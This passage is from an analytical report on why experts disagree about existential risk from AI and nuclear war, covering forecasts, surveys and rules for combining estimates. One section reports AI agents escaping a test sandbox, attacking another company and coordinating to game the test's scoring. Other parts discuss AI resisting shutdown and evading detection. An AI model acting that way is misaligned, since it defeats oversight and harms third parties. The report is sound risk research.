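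Premise 5 describes a far more severe event than premise 4. Carlsmith reckons that the $1 trillion of damage in premise 4 is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. The world could easily survive the event in premise 4. Premise 5 is not extinction either, since people could lose all their power and stay alive.

### The superforecasters and the reviewers

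The forecasting company Good Judgment collected the superforecasters' estimates, which Carlsmith discusses in his post *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Multiplied together, their probabilities come to 42%, twice his 21%. These figures don't suggest that they expected AI to stay weak or to be easy to make safe. Their doubts began at premise 4 and were greatest at premise 5.

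The product of their six figures and the product of his differ by a factor of about 25. On the logarithmic scale used earlier in this report, occurrence accounts for 8% of that gap, severity for 65% and stakes for 27%. In the XPT, by contrast, occurrence accounted for 84% of the gap over extinction from AI. Different people took part, but the choice of event probably explains much of the contrast. The XPT's event was the death of a tenth of humanity, far worse than the $1 trillion of damage in Carlsmith's. A belief that people would contain AI after a trillion-dollar disaster therefore counts as doubt about severity when the event is Carlsmith's, but as doubt about occurrence when it is the XPT's.

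The split is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but they said 1% when asked for the overall probability. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the most worried reviewers, gave six figures that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Some critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters may not fully assume that earlier premises are true when judging later ones, or may hesitate to give any single step a probability near 100%, so each extra step lowers the result. Soares objected that the argument could just as well be reversed by listing everything that has to go right for humanity to survive.

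Carlsmith tried shorter and more optimistic versions of the argument and adjusted his figures to give about 5% each time, though he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also pointed out that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises was false, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound. If the superforecasters' 1% is the better summary of their view, it differs from his 5% by only a factor of five, and there is no way to tell which premises account for the difference.

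Two reviewers were sceptical for different reasons. An anonymous software engineer gave only 10% to premise 4 but 90% to premise 5, because early warnings would probably prevent a trillion-dollar failure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, gave 65% to premise 4 and 20% to premise 5. He thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily with good cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI systems. Their overall estimates were both low, at 2% for the engineer and 0.5% for Aschenbrenner. Evidence that warnings work should matter a lot to the engineer, and evidence that people can recover after a large failure should matter a lot to Aschenbrenner.

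Aschenbrenner also gave premise 6 only 50%, because he thought the values of systems that had escaped correction might be only slightly wrong, or even better than human values. Carlsmith was less inclined to defer to the superforecasters' 40% on this premise because he considers it largely a matter of ethics, and skill at forecasting elections and wars doesn't make someone an authority on whether the loss of human power would be a tragedy.

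The nine reviewers differed most on premises 3 and 5, but the philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate for both. The other eight differed most on premise 4. Among those eight, the first four premises together account for 57% of the variance in the logarithm of the estimated probability that humanity loses power. Premise 5 accounts for 13%, and the covariance between premise 5 and the first four combined accounts for the remaining 30%. Including Thorstad makes the total variance eight times as large and raises the covariance share to 45%.

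One would expect a positive covariance if a single belief, about whether people can correct AI systems, affects experts' answers about both whether a catastrophe will occur and how severe it would be. But a handful of reviewers chosen for a particular project can't establish that the covariance is generally positive.

Many researchers who worry about existential risk from AI accept *instrumental convergence*. This is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means of achieving them, such as money, computing power and protection from being switched off. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of this claim and that none of the leading defences establishes it. Extra money might be useful to almost any system with a goal, but it doesn't follow that most such systems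 would try to disempower humanity.

These estimates date from 2021 to 2023, and the first two premises look much more likely now. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes AI agents that contact suppliers and negotiate contracts, and AI systems that have helped scientists design new viruses. If everyone gave each of those two premises 95% and changed nothing else, the product of Carlsmith's original figures would rise from 5% to 9%, and the superforecasters' from 0.21% to 0.26%. The gap would grow, so agreeing that AI is advancing quickly wouldn't be enough to resolve the disagreement.

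### What three broader studies can separate

Carlsmith's reviewers were few and unusually well informed. The following three studies are larger and cover a wider range of opinion, but none includes separate questions about occurrence and severity.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, about a tenth of those he emailed. Two-thirds were academics. Only about ten were AI safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship programme Field was affiliated with. Participants' ratings of their agreement with nine statements formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool that humans can control, and people in the other saw future AI as an agent that might escape control.

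Some of the survey's statements help to locate the disagreement. For example, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, which is mainly a view about timing. The survey also found that 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which could be a reason to think either that a catastrophe won't happen or that the damage would be limited. The 43% who thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks might have meant that such events are unlikely or that they would be mild. Agreement ratings also can't be multiplied together, so the survey can't show how much of a disagreement is about whether a catastrophe occurs and how much is about its severity.

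Field found that the least worried participants were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all participants, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. He suggests that explaining the basic concepts would improve communication. It might, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the correlation doesn't show that reading makes people worried. Thorstad, who has written a paper on instrumental convergence, still gave one of the lowest estimates of any reviewer.

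*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, looks at arguments instead of ratings. It uses several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and to label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value. It then compares optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the underlying points on which pairs of arguments conflict.

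| Type of premise | Average share of underlying conflicts | Share expected from how often people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The guests mostly disagreed about how AI works and what it will do, rather than about present facts or whether extinction would be bad. Such disagreements can concern either occurrence or severity, since both involve forecasts and causes, so the individual arguments are more informative. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks that good AI systems will counter bad ones. Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible, argues in effect that an existential failure leaves no second chance. (The models compared the two men's arguments from separate interviews.) Their disagreement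 about gradual progress bears mainly on whether a catastrophe occurs, while their disagreement about recovery bears mainly on how severe it would be.

A reader could sort the study's other conflicts the same way, but only by reading the arguments closely, because the labels don't make this distinction. The podcast's guests are also not a random sample of experts. The topic may explain why values played a small part, since few people would defend extinction on a podcast. Carlsmith's premise 6, which is about a loss of power, produced much more disagreement about values.

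The largest of the three is the latest AI Impacts survey, which appeared in September 2026 but used answers from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the group invited nearly 20,000 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. On the general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The median had doubled since the previous survey, in 2023, while the mean rose only slightly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 figures as 5% and 16.2%.

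The survey can't show why. Researchers might have come to think that loss of control was more likely, or that it would be worse if it happened. The question also still combines extinction with disempowerment, so it has the same weakness as the broad top harm level in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

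### Eight weeks of argument

Surveys don't let anyone ask respondents to explain their answers. To try to fix this, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find the causes of their disagreement. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

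Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, wrote comments, made forecasts and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the remaining disagreement.

The medians hardly moved. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but the debate may have had little to do with that. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

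The institute identified four long-term disagreements behind the gap:

- How long it will take AI to far surpass humans in every relevant field. This is about timing.
- How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction. This is about occurrence.
- Whether killing everyone would still be difficult for a very advanced AI system. This is about severity.
- How well society will respond to the danger. This bears on both occurrence and severity.

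The study didn't measure how much each kind of disagreement contributed, and its main forecasts don't separate extinction from collapse. One reader who shared most of the concerned group's estimates said he thought extinction was about one-fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. So people counted on the same side can still disagree about severity.

The groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The concerned participants pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Slow change in the past is weak evidence about a technology that could speed up research itself. The comparison with other species is also weak. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but never controlled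 the fate of mice, and that chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

Many sceptics regarded their own estimates as worryingly high, and one wrote that AI systems would probably have "massive power" eventually. Another thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy, since both were far too high. The sceptics tended to distrust long theoretical arguments about the future, which is reasonable given how often such arguments have failed. The concerned participants gave these arguments more weight, which is also reasonable when no record of the danger could exist.

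### Timing as a third source of disagreement

The two groups' forecasts of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% and 40%. This suggests that part of their disagreement about 2100 may be about when bad outcomes would happen.

A simple example shows how large that part could be. Suppose that two forecasters both think there is a 30% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a thousand years. One thinks that if it happens, there is an 80% chance it happens by 2100. The other puts that chance at 2%. Their probabilities of extinction by 2100 are

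30% × 80% = 24%

30% × 2% = 0.6%

An analyst who asked only about extinction by 2100 would find a 40-fold disagreement between two forecasters who agree about the long run. The gap would count as a disagreement about whether extinction occurs by then, but it would be misleading to say the second forecaster thinks AI won't kill everyone.

Timing can't explain all of the closer agreement, since the thousand-year question also counted outcomes such as the loss of half the human population and very low well-being. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises provide a rough check. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200, and at most 6% if AGI that arrives later is no more dangerous. Their estimate for 2070 was 1%,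 so extending the deadline by 130 years raises the estimate a few times over but leaves it far below 30%. These were different people answering a different question, but the wider set of outcomes probably also explains much of the closer agreement between the two groups in the collaboration.

Dates matter more as warnings become more immediate. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, estimated a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article changes this to "this decade", which moves the deadline about six years earlier. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A sceptic could reject only the "very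 near term", or could accept that control might be lost soon but doubt that anyone would die.

An analyst can isolate disagreement about timing by asking experts how likely the same level of harm is by several dates, such as 2035, 2100 and 3000. Forecasts for 3000 are unlikely to be accurate, but their purpose is to find out whether someone who gives a low probability for 2100 means "not soon" or "not ever".

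### Finding the questions that matter

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the participants in the collaboration looked for cruxes they could check by 2030. A *conditional tree* is one way to organise these questions. It begins with an early question, such as whether AI systems can resist being shut down by 2030. Each answer leads to a further question, such as whether governments agree on limits, and each branch ends in a probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith's six premises correspond to the single path on which every answer is yes. A full tree also gives probabilities for the other paths.

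Most questions that sound relevant matter little. The Forecasting Research Institute compared questions on two measures. The *value of information* is how much a person can expect to learn about the catastrophe from the answer. The *value of discrimination* is how much the answer is expected to narrow the disagreement between two people.

These invented answers show how both measures work. The question is whether independent testers will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and resist shutdown.

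| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of a catastrophe by 2100 if yes | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of a catastrophe by 2100 if no | 22% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a catastrophe by 2100 now | 25% | 1% |

The value of information can be calculated from *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. For a probability p, it is

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

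The concerned forecaster's uncertainty, H(25%), is 0.811. After she learns the answer to the question, it would average 60% × H(27%) + 40% × H(22%), or 0.809. She can therefore expect to lose only 0.3% of her uncertainty, whereas knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it. By the same calculation, the sceptic can expect the question to remove about 7% of his.

For the value of discrimination, the gap between them is now 24 percentage points. It would still be 24 points if the answer were yes, but 21.5 if it were no. Using the average of their two probabilities, a 40% chance of yes, the expected gap is

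40% × 24 + 60% × 21.5 = 22.5 points

Learning the answer to the question would therefore close 1.5 points, or about 6%, of the disagreement, but only because the two forecasters disagree about how likely a yes is. Each forecaster's current estimate is the average of the two estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. If both gave yes the same probability, a narrower gap after one answer would be offset by a wider gap after the other, unless one answer left the sceptic's estimate higher than the concerned forecaster's.

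The collaboration's leading crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that AI systems had certain autonomous abilities, including avoiding deactivation outside a controlled environment. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap for a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. News about AI's short-term economic effects and about progress in many of its capabilities seemed to matter even less.

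The concerned group's most informative questions were mostly about whether researchers would learn to align AI systems with human goals, while the sceptics' were more often about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. Research that reassured one group might therefore not reassure the other. The questions about lethal technologies also seem to bear more on how severe a catastrophe would be, and those about power-seeking more on whether one occurs. Future projects could check this by measuring how much each answer would change a person's separate estimates of occurrence and severity, instead of only the combined risk.

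### What the Hugging Face breach is evidence of

Something close to such a demonstration took place in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation and published their findings in August. Smartmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and game it.

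The breach is evidence about premises 3 and 4. In 2021, Carlsmith listed breaking out of contained environments and gaining unauthorised access to resources among the "warning shots" that should worry people. A leading company's training and precautions didn't prevent either. Hundreds of agents also worked together without permission, and Carlsmith had named coordination as an advantage AI systems might have over people.

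It is less clear how much this should change a sceptic's mind. The agents were taking a hacking test, so their hacking is not surprising. They seem to have been pursuing a better test result, not lasting power over anyone. Still, they broke into another company to get it, which is the kind of behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. Thorstad could accept all of this and still deny the strong version of the claim.

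The breach is much weaker evidence about conditional severity, which is the chance that humanity permanently loses control if AI systems have already caused more than $1 trillion of damage. Nothing in the investigators' findings suggests that the breach came anywhere near that scale, so it can't show how often failures that large would lead to permanent loss of control.

Each side can still find support for its view of severity. A sceptic may point out that investigators worked out what the agents had done, and argue that people will improve their defences after each failure. A concerned researcher may answer that people can learn only from the failures they detect. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which attempts humans would catch, so there could be fewer warning shots as the danger grows. If so, success at containing weak systems is little evidence that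 people could contain strong ones.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a trillion-dollar failure at 4%, and the chance that such a failure would lead to permanent disempowerment at 10%. If a breach leads her to double the first figure, her estimate for disempowerment by this route rises from 0.4% to 0.8%, even though she has learned nothing about how likely such a failure is to lead to disempowerment.

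People's response to the breach may be better evidence about severity than the breach itself. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of human extinction at about half, told Reuters that this was not enough and that companies could stop on their own, Smartmania reports. If companies slow down after a failure that did limited damage, that is some reason to expect a stronger response to a much larger failure. A more direct test would be to rehearse a large failure and measure how long defenders take to find and shut down every copy of an escaped system.

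## Combining judgments when experts differ on both questions

A government that consults several experts usually wants a single estimate. Expert A gives the event a 1% chance and a toll of 1 billion, and expert B gives it a 10% chance and a toll of 100 million, so both expect 10 million deaths. But averaging their probabilities and their tolls separately, then multiplying the two averages, gives about 30 million expected deaths, three times the figure they agree on.

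### Averaging A and B

The average of the two probabilities is 5.5%, and the average of the two death tolls is 550 million:

5.5% × 550 million = 30.25 million

The sum goes wrong because it partly combines B's high probability with A's high death toll, and neither expert believes in that combination.

Suppose the government thinks A and B are equally likely to be right. The chance of the event is then 5.5%. But if the event happens, that is evidence for B, who thought it ten times as likely as A did. The government should therefore give B's death toll ten times as much weight as A's:

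(1 × 1 billion + 10 × 100 million) / 11 = 182 million

5.5% × 182 million = 10 million

Geometric means also give 10 million. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, which is 3.16% for the probabilities and 316 million for the deaths. With geometric means, averaging first and multiplying first always give the same result.

Using geometric means to combine the experts' judgments is convenient, but it can give the wrong expected toll. Suppose expert C expects a 1% chance of 100 million deaths, and expert D a 10% chance of 1 billion. Their expected tolls are 1 million and 100 million. The geometric means of their probabilities and death tolls multiply to 10 million, but a government that thinks C and D equally likely to be right should expect 50.5 million deaths, the average of the two expected tolls.

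Geometric averaging gives a stranger result when the analyst applies it to A's and B's complete forecasts. The analyst has to rescale the averaged probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

| Outcome | A | B | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 99% | 90% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 100 million deaths | 0% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| 1 billion deaths | 1% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

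Both experts think the event could happen, but in the geometric column its probability is zero. For each death toll, one of the experts gives a probability of zero, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. The experts give zeros because we assume, for simplicity, that each is certain of the toll.

### What speaks for each rule

Arithmetic averaging, or *linear pooling*, keeps probabilities consistent. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. The arithmetic mean is one-third for each outcome. The geometric mean of the odds, a common alternative, gives 32.5% for each, or only 97.5% in total. Rescaling brings the total to 100%, but then the probability of one outcome depends on whether the analyst also asked about the others.

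*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) gives another argument for linear pooling. If a group uses any other rule, there is always some alternative answer that every member expects to be more accurate than the group's.

The main argument for geometric averaging is that it gives the same result whether experts' probabilities are updated on new evidence before or after they are combined. Suppose a discovery triples both A's and B's odds for the event. Linear averaging gives 14.0% if their probabilities are updated first, but 14.9% if they are averaged first. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula can have both this property of geometric averaging and the consistency of linear pooling. It also cites critics who see no need for either property, since a group's combined probabilities are not the beliefs of any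 one person.

Geometric averaging also gives more influence to very low estimates. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests this may be why geometric averaging usually does better than linear pooling on real forecasts. However, that evidence comes from questions whose answers people could check. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 3% and another at one in a billion. The arithmetic mean is 1.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds is about 1 in 180,000. If the second forecaster only meant "very unlikely", the geometric result would depend heavily on a number that wasn't meant literally.

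Both rules can fail when experts know different things. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn, look at it and put it back. Suppose a tenth of the balls are white. Each person then estimates the probability that they drew an even number of white balls in total. Someone who has drawn a white ball says 10%, because the total is even only if the other person drew one too. If both say 10%, either rule gives an average of 10%. But an observer who knows the set-up can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly even.

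Geometric averaging would give the right answer here if the analyst applied it to all four possible pairs of balls. Each person assigns zero probability to the pairs that don't fit what they saw, which leaves only the pair with two white balls. The same property that gave an absurd result for A and B is useful here because these zeros reflect real knowledge. Forecasters of extinction mostly rely on the same published evidence, so their zeros deserve much less trust.

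Mongin's problem also disappears once the two people hear each other's answers, which is a good reason to let experts discuss a question before averaging their estimates. When they can't discuss it and their evidence is independent, the right answer may lie outside the range of their estimates. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who start at 50% and each move to 25% after finding separate evidence. Together, their evidence justifies 10%. If they had started at 10% and each moved to 25%, their combined evidence would justify 50%.

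Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that linear pooling can be justified as a procedure but not as a way of finding the truth. They think the best alternative depends on whether the experts' information is shared or private. For a cost-benefit calculation about a catastrophe, the arithmetic mean of complete forecasts still seems the better default, because expected deaths are proportional to probability. The analyst should also report the geometric mean, since a large gap between the two shows that a few high estimates dominate the arithmetic mean.

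### Keeping the estimates separate

An analyst can also choose not to average the forecasts. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the subject, includes methods that use imprecise probabilities, which represent a group's opinion as a set of probabilities instead of one. A government can then check whether a policy looks good on every forecast in the set. If it does, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision, but otherwise the government still has to decide how much weight to give each forecast.

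Even then, the analyst must keep each expert's two answers together. If the report gives only the ranges, 1% to 10% for the probability and 100 million to 1 billion for the death toll, a reader could conclude that expected deaths lie anywhere between 1 million and 100 million, even though A's and B's answers both imply 10 million.

Their agreement on 10 million may not be very reassuring, though. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes a decision-maker whose experts agree on what an option is worth but hold very different beliefs about what will happen. These differences make her doubt the experts, so she chooses a safer option that none of them prefers. This is reasonable if she thinks the agreement is a coincidence. A and B can't both be right about the probability, so their matching totals are little evidence that 10 million is correct.

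### When people agree for opposite reasons

People can support the same policy even when they disagree about both facts and values. Suppose two advisers support a treaty that would let only one international body build advanced AI. One thinks the body would keep its power permanently, and would welcome that. The other would hate a permanent monopoly but expects the body to give up its power within ten years. They agree on the treaty only because their disagreements cancel out. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*.

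Agreement based on conflicting reasons is a problem for the *Pareto principle*, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin argues that a policymaker needs reasons for a choice, and that people's preferences alone aren't reasons. If she may rely only on the people's own reasons, and those conflict, she has no basis for choosing between them. The shared preference may still be correct, but the agreement gives her no reason to think so.

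Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so the duel is worth

85% × 1 + 15% × (−5) = 0.1

to both of them, and both prefer it to no duel. If society instead averages their beliefs, each has a 50% chance of winning. If it also averages their values, either result is worth (1 − 5) / 2 = −2, so the duel is clearly worse than no duel. Gilboa and colleagues don't claim that the duel should be stopped, only that the men's agreement doesn't justify it.

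"Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes" proposes that society should follow people's shared preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the relevant outcomes. In that case, if everyone is indifferent between two options, society should be indifferent too. The paper proves that this condition holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted sum of individuals' probabilities and its values are a weighted sum of individuals' values. Earlier theorems had shown that such averaging is generally impossible under the unrestricted Pareto principle, which applies even when people disagree about probabilities.

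The weights for beliefs don't have to match the weights for values. A government could give an atmospheric scientist extra weight on what smoke does to crops, but no extra weight on how bad extinction would be. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and even allows one person to get all the weight.

The proposal requires arithmetic averaging of beliefs, so it has the problem with new evidence described above. Agreement on probabilities can also be misleading, as the urn example shows. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that the condition can force society to follow a preference that everybody would abandon after pooling their private information. A planner who knew people's beliefs well enough to apply the condition could already pool that information for them.

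Another objection is that people can agree on every fact and still support a policy for opposite reasons. Mongin imagines a bridge that will certainly end a traditional way of life and make poor people better off. Some residents want only the first effect and others only the second, but both groups support the bridge because each thinks the effect it wants outweighs the other. Mongin thinks their agreement is spurious too. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013), Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler take a different view. They argue that tastes can't be wrong, so a trade based on different tastes is fine, whereas a trade based on incompatible beliefs means somebody is mistaken. They would accept a shared preference only if some single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. The duel fails this test because each man needs a better than 83% chance of winning, and they can't both have one.

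The theorem distinguishes beliefs from values. In catastrophic risk, occurrence and severity are both matters of belief, while stakes are a matter of values. A and B may have the same values, and their case only resembles spurious unanimity. The theorem supports averaging their complete forecasts, which gives 10 million expected deaths, but not averaging their probabilities and death tolls separately.

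### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three defences against catastrophe: prevention, response while the catastrophe is still spreading, and resilience once it is global. Disagreements about occurrence and disagreements about severity affect the choice between these defences differently.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. A prevention programme would make a catastrophe 10% less likely. A resilience programme, such as food stores and refuges, would make extinction 30% less likely if a catastrophe happened. The table applies these invented effects to the XPT's medians for 2100. It assumes that extinction would kill 8 billion people and any lesser catastrophe 800 million.

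| | Expected lives saved by prevention | Expected lives saved by resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 3.7 million | 1.6 million |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 10.4 million | 11.9 million |
| AI, superforecasters | 4.4 million | 8.2 million |
| AI, AI experts | 31 million | 65 million |

On nuclear weapons, the superforecasters should choose prevention and the experts should choose resilience. On AI, both groups should choose resilience, even though they disagree far more about whether an AI catastrophe will happen. Doubling the chance of a catastrophe doubles the value of both programmes, so it doesn't change which one is better. It does affect how much the government should spend on the risk in total.

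The choice depends on severity and stakes. Let s be the chance of extinction given a catastrophe, and V the number of times worse extinction is than a lesser catastrophe. If prevention cuts the chance of a catastrophe by a share a, and resilience cuts s by a share b, then resilience is better when

s × (V − 1) × (b − a) > a

Counting only deaths, V is 10, and resilience is the better of these programmes if s is above 5.6%. For nuclear weapons, the superforecasters' severity of 1.85% is below that threshold and the experts' 6.9% is above it. For AI, both groups' severities are well above it, at 17.8% and 25%. If someone considers extinction 100 times as bad as the lesser catastrophe, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and resilience is better in all four rows. Disagreement about stakes can therefore matter as much to this choice as disagreement about severity.

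If both programmes achieved the same 10% cut, prevention would always be better, because it also saves people from catastrophes that would not have caused extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat equal percentage cuts as equally valuable because their calculation counts only extinction. Even someone who cares only about extinction may have a reason to prevent lesser catastrophes. *Extinction of the human species* argues that a civilisation that avoids them will be better able to handle threats that could kill everyone.

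Two experts who gave identical forecasts could still choose different programmes because they disagreed about the programmes' effects. Food stores might help survivors of a nuclear winter, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a deliberate attacker could anticipate people's plans for survival. If an AI system were trying to kill everybody, refuges might reduce the chance of extinction by much less than 30%.

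The value of responding to a catastrophe depends on how the harm spreads. For harm that grows in many steps, such as an epidemic, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend early detection and plans that people can carry out quickly. But a few people with access to nuclear weapons can do enormous damage in one step, which leaves fewer chances to intervene. So if two experts both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, but one expects months of growing damage and the other a sudden collapse, only the first has much reason to pay for a rapid-response team.

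Experts can also agree on the chance of extinction but disagree about how the last survivors would die. One may fear years without harvests, while another may fear a pandemic that reaches every community. *No Place to Hide*, a study of which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, finds that nowhere is resilient to all of them. Australia does well across the widest range of them but would still need trade and international cooperation. Isolation helps against a pandemic, but a country that relies on imported food or medicine can't isolate itself for long.

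### A model report

A report on a panel's forecasts should let readers repeat the calculations and apply a different averaging rule. The following example uses six invented experts who answered the two sample questions about nuclear war given earlier. A real report would print both questions in full.

"The event" means more than 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons within a five-year period. "Extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people are left as a result. Both questions cover the period up to the end of 2100.

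| Expert | Chance of the event | Chance of extinction if it happens | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.025% |
| 5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Median | 5% | 1% | 0.06% |

Experts who thought the event more likely also tended to think it more severe. The correlation between the logarithms of the two answers is 0.55, but with only six experts, this could easily be chance. Occurrence accounts for 27% of the variance in the logarithm of extinction risk, severity for 38%, and the covariance between them for 35%. The arithmetic mean of the six extinction risks is 0.23%, and the geometric mean is 0.054%. Expert 6's estimate alone accounts for 72% of the arithmetic mean. The survey did not cover how many people would die if the event fell short of extinction, how extinction would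 come about, how much worse extinction would be than a lesser catastrophe, or how particular policies would change the answers.

Multiplying the separate averages for the two questions would give 7.2% × 2.1%, or 0.15%, which is too low. For A and B, the same method gave a figure that was too high. The direction of the error depends on the correlation between experts' answers to the two questions, so readers can't correct it unless the report includes each expert's pair of answers.

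The first item under "not asked", the typical death toll of a nuclear war that falls short of extinction, could decide how a government spends its money. Suppose the government is choosing between the same two programmes as before and counts only deaths. If such a war would typically kill 20 million people, extinction would be 400 times as bad, and resilience would be better for any severity above about 0.13%. All six experts' estimates are above that. If such a war would typically kill 800 million, the threshold would be 5.6%, and all six estimates are below it. The experts' severities differ by a factor of 25, but in either case they would all choose the same programme.
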